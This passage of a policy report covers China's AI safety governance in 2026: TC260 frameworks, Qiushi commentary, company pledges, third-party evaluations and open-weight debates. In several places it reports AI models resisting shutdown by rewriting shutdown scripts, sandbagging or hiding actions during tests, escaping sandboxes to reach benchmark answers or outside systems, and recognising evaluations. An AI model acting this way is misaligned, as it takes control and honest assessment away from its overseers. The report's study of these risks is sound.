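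A speech by Xi Jinping has no legal force, but officials throughout the bureaucracy copy its wording into their own texts. TC260's drafters wrote in their preface that they were looking for answers to four questions Xi had asked in July. Officials look to *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, for the current line. Its articles aren't binding either, and their weight depends largely on who signed them.

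### Three versions of the framework

The 2024 version divides risks into faults in the technology and dangers in its use. The two later versions add a third class, indirect effects on society. Some examples of the wording in all three, as given by TC260, Sheehan and Singer and Geopolitechs:

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In extreme cases, AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | People should "retain the final decision-making authority", with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations | Models may deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |
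| Misuse | AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons | "Extremist groups and terrorists" could learn about weapons from AI, so developers should keep such data out of training | Attackers can launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language |
| Labour | AI is "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | A "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" | AI affects the structure of society (社会结构) |

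Observers differed over TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described it as "including frontier risks", while Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it was "super high level" and very light on what Americans would call AI safety. Both descriptions are fair, because the framework lists weapons and runaway AI but doesn't go into much detail about either. A short list of dangers could still serve its stated aim, which was to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and others.

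The 2025 version of the framework kept the same structure. The main changes were finer risk categories and a system for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

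In the English text of the 2025 version, "loss of control" can refer to misuse, so anyone searching for the phrase needs to check the context. One passage warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" that could help someone build missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The concern there is that terrorists could obtain the information. An appendix on trustworthy AI addresses loss of control over the AI itself, which comes first in its list of principles.

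People involved in the drafting told Sheehan that they did not yet know what they thought about these passages. Officials risk little by adding a danger to a non-binding list, and doing so gives them a reason to commission research before they commit themselves. The 2025 passages are therefore poor evidence that officials were convinced of the dangers. The employment passage may have reflected firmer views, since officials could already see the problem.

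Different people may have drafted the third version. CNCERT, the national emergency response team, organised the work in 2025. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the CAC's WeChat account, instead lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the organisations that did the research and drafting.

### Deceptive models in an official text

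The third version contains the clearest traces so far of Western safety research in a Chinese policy document. In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", the drafters describe three things that models have done:

- Some refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on working.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a better assessment.
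- One or more broke out of a closed test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The first claim closely matches the Palisade experiments on OpenAI's o3, which CAICT had cited by name in January, and the third is recognisably the Hugging Face incident. The resemblance is too specific to be a coincidence. But the drafters attribute all three claims to "relevant industry reports" (业界相关报道) and name no company, laboratory or paper, so a reader who wanted to check them would not know where to look.

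The second item fills a gap in the earlier Chinese literature. When Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their co-authors adapted Bostrom's treacherous turn in 2021, they left out the idea that a system might behave well in tests in order to be released. Five years later, the state's own framework describes a related danger as behaviour already seen in models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety testing.

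These borrowings come from experiments and an accident. They show that the drafters followed technical news from abroad, but not that *AI 2027* or Amodei persuaded them. Recursive self-improvement is closer to the essays, but the drafters did not need a foreign source for it. By November, Chinese developers were discussing it openly, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

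The document also uses *anquan* in its full sense, which covers both safety and security. A few pages after discussing models that deceive their testers, it lists, under faults in the technology, the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. It calls promoting innovation the first priority, and on "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险) its opening principles go no further than a call to "actively study" guidelines that everyone could agree on.

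State media said little about the framework's more alarming passages when presenting it to the public. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, was concerned that China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Neither official mentioned tests for deception, though such a system could eventually include them.

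### Xi's speech and the CAC's warning

Xi gave the speech that the drafters quote at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before, on 17 July 2026. The state broadcaster's website summarised his four questions: how people should get along with machines that begin to think, how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when gaps keep widening.

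In the English version quoted by MIRI, Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", so countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run "both fast and steadily".

Official commentators wrote much more about the horse. A Xinhua commentary issued the same day paraphrased the safety passage as a call to keep AI "safe and controllable", without using the phrase "loss of control". Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained what running steadily meant, and its examples of risk were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of personal data. An official who relied on these summaries could have missed the new element in the speech.

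The fifth principle of TC260's 2026 framework, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", identifies agents' behaviour running out of control as a prominent risk. It then repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. In July, analysts were unsure whether Xi was talking about the behaviour of machines. Xi's meaning may still be uncertain, but TC260, which writes the standards, has adopted this reading.

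Xi cited no source, and "loss of control" is too common a phrase to show where he got it. Officials must act on the speech, but companies must do so only if officials turn it into rules. An earlier case suggests how officials might do that. In April 2025 Xi called for AI emergency response, and that September TC260 published guidelines on it. The guidelines grade harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks on four levels, and the examples at the top level include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. TC260 had adapted its existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents. These give companies some practice at reporting and containing an accident but do not prepare them for a model that resists containment.

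The CAC has since raised the missing subject. According to the main headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* on 10 September 2026, China's AI regulator had flagged risks of loss of control and of AI combined with biology. The warning doesn't oblige developers to do anything, but the CAC can add questions to the assessments they must already file. The warning came before Amodei's September essay, so it can't have been a reaction to it.

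The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the fears of researchers at the American company Anthropic had also drawn attention in China, where policymakers had already "been preparing for some of the same risks".

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest official wording appeared on 16 November in the *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), roughly "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". The article is signed Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution. The name may well be a pen name shared by several writers, a common practice in Party journals.

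One sentence attracted foreign attention. In it, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals "inconsistent with human expectations", and that there might even be major safety risks "that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存). Even if 智能爆发 means only a looser "burst", the clause about goals is an argument about misalignment.

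The sentence ends a paragraph about risks that cross borders. Before it, Qing discusses faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and military AI that leaves commanders less time to decide. Qing uses these examples to argue that no country can manage the risks alone, which leads to the article's main subject, international governance. Qing complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and that "individual countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

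Qing's proposals are much less dramatic than the warning. Qing wants countries to share tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, to draw safety red lines and to keep AI under human control. Qing also wants governments to respect one another's choice of regulatory model and leave room for industry to experiment, and suggests starting cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing does not ask for a pause, slower development, limits on training or licensing of the most powerful models.

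Qing argues that governments trust one another too little to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment, so they should first build trust on easier projects, such as better weather warnings. This seems a strange answer to a threat to human survival, though it would make sense if there were plenty of time. But Qing also writes that international negotiations take years while the technology changes daily, and that risks tend to spread widely before governance catches up. The article does not explain how a slow start would deal with the fastest of those risks.

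It also cites no Western safety writer. Its named sources are Xi and the World Bank. But in July, *Qiushi*'s website had published the Western argument and named its proponents in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" The commentary, signed Zhong Yan, explains the Hugging Face incident with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paper clips and uses up the Earth to do it. Zhong accepts that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it pursues one goal hard enough. Zhong also quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and includes the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

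Zhong concludes that a growing number of people see the risk as real, and that refusing to develop AI would be the wrong response. The commentary is direct evidence that people who produce the Party's theory journal know Bostrom's argument. Its two editors, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, also planned an extract from Qing's article that the website ran on 27 November. This makes it less likely that Qing arrived at the argument independently, though it doesn't prove that Qing had read Bostrom.

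### A policy shift or the journal's own view?

Sheehan judged this to be the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, which encourages the view that Party policy had shifted. The extract of 27 November gives this view some support. The website's editors reprinted the sentence about human survival in full eleven days after the article appeared, when foreigners had already begun discussing it, so it was evidently not a mistake that someone in Beijing wanted to hide.

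The article may instead express the journal's own opinion. In June, *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), which comes from the same publishing house as *Qiushi*, ran an article by Yang Jianlei that took nearly the opposite position. Yang described panic about machines replacing people as a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgment, and wrote that AI has no consciousness or values of its own and is ultimately a tool of production. Party editors approved both articles. But Yang wrote before the Hugging Face incident and Xi's speech, so the Party line may have changed between June and November.

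The article is best read as developing a position that the standards committee had taken two months earlier, though it uses starker words and appeared in a more prominent place. The September framework had already listed risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) among those that require prompt measures, and had warned about recursive self-improvement. Qing combined the two and added the step about goals. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may also have had the talks in mind. The same sentence would look more like a shift in policy if it appeared in a Party decision or a regulation, or if someone attached a demand to it.

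### Still no AI law

A comprehensive AI law could turn some of this language into legal duties, but China does not have one. Since the government promised a draft in 2023, legal scholars have done most of the visible work. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published the third expert proposal. The two earlier proposals include provisions on extreme risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the new proposal as a "basic law" that is only 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and would leave the details to later regulations.

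The Nanjing scholars would ban some uses of AI outright, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and unlawful mass surveillance. Their high-risk category covers courts, hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure, along with systems capable of "social mobilization". In Concordia AI's summary, neither list mentions loss of control, so a system that can deceive its testers would count as high-risk under this draft only if it also fell into one of the listed categories.

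The same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. A short law supplemented by flexible regulations would meet part of that objection. Scholars' drafts were still in the news in October. Beijing seems to prefer adding AI provisions to existing laws, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law.

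Chinese regulation applies mainly to companies that provide AI services, and exempts research and the open release of models, according to an article in *Science* by the lead drafters of the first two draft laws and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They considered these exemptions good for innovation but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways.

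### What the state enforces

The binding rules concern what AI systems say to the public. Companies must register their models with the CAC, test them before release, mainly for banned content, and label AI-generated material. The newest major regulation, on AI companions, has applied since 15 July 2026. It bans services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and it requires parental consent for users under 14 and separate modes for different age groups.

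The regulators softened other parts of that regulation before finalizing it. Their draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user was in serious danger, for example of suicide. The final text requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected the regulators to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. Having a human take over a chat is far simpler than controlling a misaligned agent, and even that proved too expensive to require. Companies will probably object to the cost if regulators try to make "always under human control" a legal duty.

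Zhong's July commentary makes a good argument against relying on content rules. Zhong writes that even if every sentence an AI produced were safe, its final actions might not be, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. The argument applies to China's registration system, which was built to check the sentences an AI produces.

In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The measures' effect will depend on standards that CAICT and others are still writing, and on whether company committees are willing to stop valuable projects.

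The other instrument is an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that guides judges in AI cases. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a company providing generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take relative to its users. Of all these texts, this comes closest to attaching a legal consequence to the behaviour that worries Western authors. However, it relies on survivors bringing lawsuits, so it can only deter a disaster or compensate for one.

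In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents, one of them running on an unreleased model, escaped during an internal test. Zhong blamed America's market-driven approach and weak attention to safety, but the incident also shows gaps in China's rules. If a Chinese laboratory ran the same test, the registration rules would probably not apply, because the laboratory would not be offering a service to the public. Its ethics committee might have to approve the project, and a court might later find the laboratory negligent. The 2026 framework describes this kind of accident, but the laboratory would largely decide for itself whether to take precautions against it.

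## What Chinese AI companies have committed to

Chinese rules leave many precautions against frontier risk to the companies' judgment, so the companies' promises and actions matter a good deal. In a signed pledge, a company states its intentions, usually in general terms. In a published framework, a developer specifies which dangers it will test for and how it will respond, so outsiders can later check whether it did what it said. A test result describes how one version of one model behaved. A release decision determines what people can use or download, and a company can make that decision carefully without having signed a pledge.

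### The two pledges

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai in English, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a framework for keeping risks below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

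The larger Chinese pledge came on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as the three start-ups, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
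- strengthen data security
- secure the software and hardware that AI runs on
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

The commitments on this list don't include conditions for halting development or deployment. A signatory could test a model rigorously, discover that it helps people make nerve agents, release it anyway and still have kept its promise about testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, finds that the main Western companies' frameworks do set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's precautions are inadequate. They also specify when to test, usually during training and both before and after deployment. These frameworks are voluntary too, and the companies may revise them.

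CAICT, a state think tank, followed up on the Chinese pledge by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references, and encouraged the companies to share their own methods of evaluating risk. This is unusually direct evidence that Western safety documents reach Chinese industry. But CAICT asked for methods, and a company can copy those without adopting the thresholds that would require it to act on the results.

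At least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). No Chinese company appears to have been among them, although Zhipu (now Z.ai) had promised in Seoul to publish one by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies, credits Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but the experts still found gaps in what all the companies disclosed.

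### Red lines and yellow lines

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks comes from a state-backed laboratory and a non-profit. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory then used to assess leading models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI systems carry out on their own without control
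- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems.

Evaluators consider where a system will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make the harm possible. Each area has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. A developer can deploy a model routinely in the green zone, below the yellow line, and keep monitoring it. If the model falls between the lines, the developer should add protections and control who gets access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

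The red-line rule is close to the stopping conditions that METR describes. The list of dangers also owes a lot to Western work. It includes deception, self-replication and automated AI research, which British and American testers look for when they worry about loss of control. They use "scheming" to describe an AI that hides its real goals, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But the guiding principle, Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", is Chinese.

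When the laboratory first applied the framework, in 2025, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone. That result predates Mythos and the Chinese models that have come close to it in hacking.

It is also unclear which companies would act on a red result. The Shanghai laboratory trains its own models, has commercial operations and may evaluate its competitors. In Asia Society's collection of observations from the July 2026 World AI Conference, the consultant Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework could force the suspension of only the laboratory's own models.

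### What CAICT and Concordia have measured

CAICT's 2025 test of coding models covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated two of the 15 models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable".

Customers can't do much with these results, because CAICT anonymises most of them. It also reports that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving, but doesn't name the model. The anonymity may be necessary, because registration for the tests is voluntary and fewer companies might sign up if they expected bad publicity. For the 2026 round, CAICT promised certificates and public results, which should give companies with good scores a reason to take part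 but does little to expose those with bad ones.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs standard tests of models' capabilities and how safely they behave, and names the models it tests. It combines the results into a "Risk Index" for each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A model with dangerous abilities and weak protections gets a high index, so the index can rise because a company has become careless or because its models have become more capable.

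An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that over a year the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that at least some Chinese developers had improved their safeguards.

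In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that protections against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had moved the platform to a second version in July, so it would be unwise to treat these findings and the earlier percentages as one series. The split reported in May is plausible, though. Companies know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon, and their customers and regulators can easily check that it does, but far fewer people check whether an agent will resist being switched off.

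### DeepSeek hires an outside tester

DeepSeek paid for the most detailed public test of a Chinese model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment, published on 26 November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's API, so it could see the model's answers but not its inner workings.

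They found V4 Pro less dangerous in all five areas than the best closed and open-weight models. It can help a user find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology tests and may help people troubleshoot laboratory work with both good and harmful uses. It is worse at covert manipulation than the previous version.

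Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases so that it could keep running. Guardrails reduced this to 12%. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 40%, and the test cannot show which, because Concordia's testers noticed that the model often recognised it was being evaluated in this kind of test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, and that V4 Pro's reasoning described one scenario as probably fictional. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, which would make 40% too low. It might also play along with an obviously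 invented story and resist shutdown less often in real work, which would make 40% too high.

The assessment came too late to affect the model's release. If "0813" is a date, as it appears to be, Concordia published more than three months after that version came out, and DeepSeek had launched a newer model, V4.1-Flash, by October. Still, the assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies don't care about loss of control, because DeepSeek paid an organisation known for warning about that danger to look for it, and gave up the right to hide the findings.

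### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, two Chinese companies each changed how they released a model because it was good at hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai compared, behind those two.

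Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It presented this as a way to help defenders, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces". It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

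Staged releases are a familiar practice among American companies, but Z.ai's restriction was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the permanent barrier at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. The delay gives defenders a head start on patching flaws the model has already found, but does not help with those it will find later, when anyone can run it. Z.ai also announced at the start when the delay would end, and did not say what test result would have led it to keep the weights private.

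Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practises, but kept general coding. It released the model in late October, with the weights due by 4 November. Moonshot used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

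| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeds almost two and a half times as often as K3. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from ordinary programming skill, because a model skilled enough to repair code can often find ways to break it.

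Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its own figures it succeeded, since K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model without the cuts to its hacking ability and came in just below it with them. But this limit moves with what other companies release, whereas a red line of the Shanghai kind is fixed. If a competitor publishes something more dangerous, Moonshot can publish something equally dangerous and still keep its word.

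Moonshot had some reason to be cautious about how its models behaved, as well as how people used them. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. The cuts to K3.1 Pro addressed misuse. Knowing less about hacking might make a model worse at escaping, but not necessarily less likely to try.

### What company leaders expect

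Chinese company heads have become more willing to talk about AGI. According to Xiao, who was arguing for cooperation with Washington, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have both discussed it publicly, emphasizing long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang has also spoken as a competitor, telling Elon Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year.

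Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" and evidently did not find it alarming. This attitude may reflect what Chinese developers expect AI to become. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, found that laboratories at the Shanghai conference understood AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". They saw it as one long-term goal among several and did not expect a conscious or godlike system. Graylin thinks this difference may cause Chinese developers and some Americans to misunderstand each other.

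Someone who expects AGI to be like a very good employee has reason to worry about jobs and about who owns it, but little reason to fear that it will outwit its makers. But a system that could do everything a DeepSeek engineer does could also help build its successor, which might exceed human level. Anyone who expects human-level AI soon but rules out anything beyond it therefore needs a further reason, such as a limit on computing power or data. Chinese developers could well cite computing power, since they are short of chips.

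Graylin's observation has exceptions. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote his viral post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Graylin's observation probably describes the usual tone of conversation at a trade fair, but it is a less reliable guide to what the people training the largest models believe.

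### Do Chinese companies test less?

Some data support Matt Sheehan's judgment that Chinese companies test far less for frontier risks than American ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

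The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. A count that starts in 2021 includes many old models, and a company that publishes a model in six sizes may reasonably test only the largest. Companies may also test in private, and CAICT's anonymous results show that some do. The figure of nine is more damaging, because results published after launch came too late to warn the first users.

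There are signs that weak testing shows up in how models behave. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a critical report from an American security think tank, states that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. But Concordia later found that DeepSeek had improved substantially since the April version and, with guardrails on, was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

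Sheehan's explanation is that complying with government rules takes up the companies' effort. Graylin heard much the same in Shanghai, where the laboratories generally treated safety as a legal obligation, found the existing rules burdensome and gave loss of control almost no priority. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped to shape Chinese AI regulation, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that frontier AI regulation does not require regular red teaming and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

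Several people told Graylin that American chip controls are also to blame, since a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. This argument is convenient for companies that want more chips, but it may be partly true, because long tests of autonomous agents use a lot of computing power. But Concordia tested DeepSeek's model in five areas from outside, through the ordinary interface, so a shortage of chips can't explain why so many Chinese models have no published results of any kind.

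Neither explanation accounts for which companies have done the most in public. Alibaba and Tencent have more staff and money than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, yet the three smaller companies provided the outside assessment, the filtered model and the staged release. Their models were near the frontier in 2026, and foreign customers have become the main source of growth for Chinese AI services, so the three may have had more to gain from reassuring people abroad. Concordia's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance, one of the giants, has since set up a safety department.

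Chinese companies probably still test less than Western ones, but the gap was closing during 2026, at least in testing for hacking. The only evidence that it is closing in testing for loss of control is that DeepSeek commissioned one report.

### The argument over open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's V4 Pro can therefore run it without the guardrails that reduced its resistance to shutdown from 40% of cases to 12%. DeepSeek cannot recall the files if someone discovers a new danger.

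Fu Ying defended openness in 2025 by arguing that open models make faults easier to find, and Moonshot says they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. For example, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests for help. Critics can still object that attackers get the same tool on the same day and need to find only one flaw that a defender has missed.

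The companies also have commercial reasons for keeping models open or closed. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and that Alibaba kept some of its own closed for business reasons. Beijing also gains from openness. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. It also points out that such releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, while American companies keep even their older models closed.

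In July 2026, however, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's report. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a three-level policy emerging in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Companies would release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay inside China.

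Western safety authors have long wanted a review before release. Keeping the most sensitive models in China could also serve safety, but it could simply deny a valuable technology to rivals, as American chip controls do. It would keep a dangerous tool from foreign hackers, but it would not help with a model that escapes its makers' control, which would be just as dangerous in China.

In mid-October the government published draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to foreigners, so the rules might eventually cover a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solves four-fifths of the tasks on a test of such cyber skills. Concordia wrote in its newsletter that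 the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

Moonshot announced its cuts about a week after the draft appeared, but it must have chosen the training data earlier, so the draft can't have prompted them. The July talks are a more plausible influence, although Moonshot was not among the three companies named as taking part.

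## What China has promised other governments

Beijing's draft export controls might keep some dangerous Chinese models away from foreigners, but they would not help a foreign government find out whether a Chinese laboratory had tested its next model for loss of control. Other countries need China's cooperation for that. Beijing has offered to cooperate many times, usually in general terms.

### Declarations, a plan and an organisation

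China's main international commitments on AI are two declarations, an action plan and a new organisation. None requires a Chinese company to test a model or withhold one from release.

In October 2023 China's Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. In passages quoted in MIRI's memo on promising signals from China, the ministry calls for using AI technology to prevent AI risks and supports discussions at the United Nations on creating "an international institution to govern AI". China can keep its promise to support the discussions by attending them. It wrote the text alone, so no other government promised anything in return.

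Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain and more than two dozen other countries. The signatories agreed that people should develop and use AI "in a manner that is safe", and that countries can best deal with many of its risks together. The declaration is the only one of the four undertakings that China and the United States share, and it sets a direction for both but no deadline or test.

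The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more specific. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists the plan's safety proposals, which include emergency response, a global system for sharing information about threats, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and mutual acceptance of test results between countries, which would let a British tester rely on a Chinese laboratory's report. But the plan came out under the World AI Conference's name, not directly from the central government, and no agency has publicly taken charge of it. The Foreign Ministry gave it some official standing by posting the text on its website.

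At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, probably based in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinate governance. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation may be more durable than a declaration, but its membership seriously limits what it can do about loss of control of AI, because the companies with the most capable models are American.

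### Geneva and Lima

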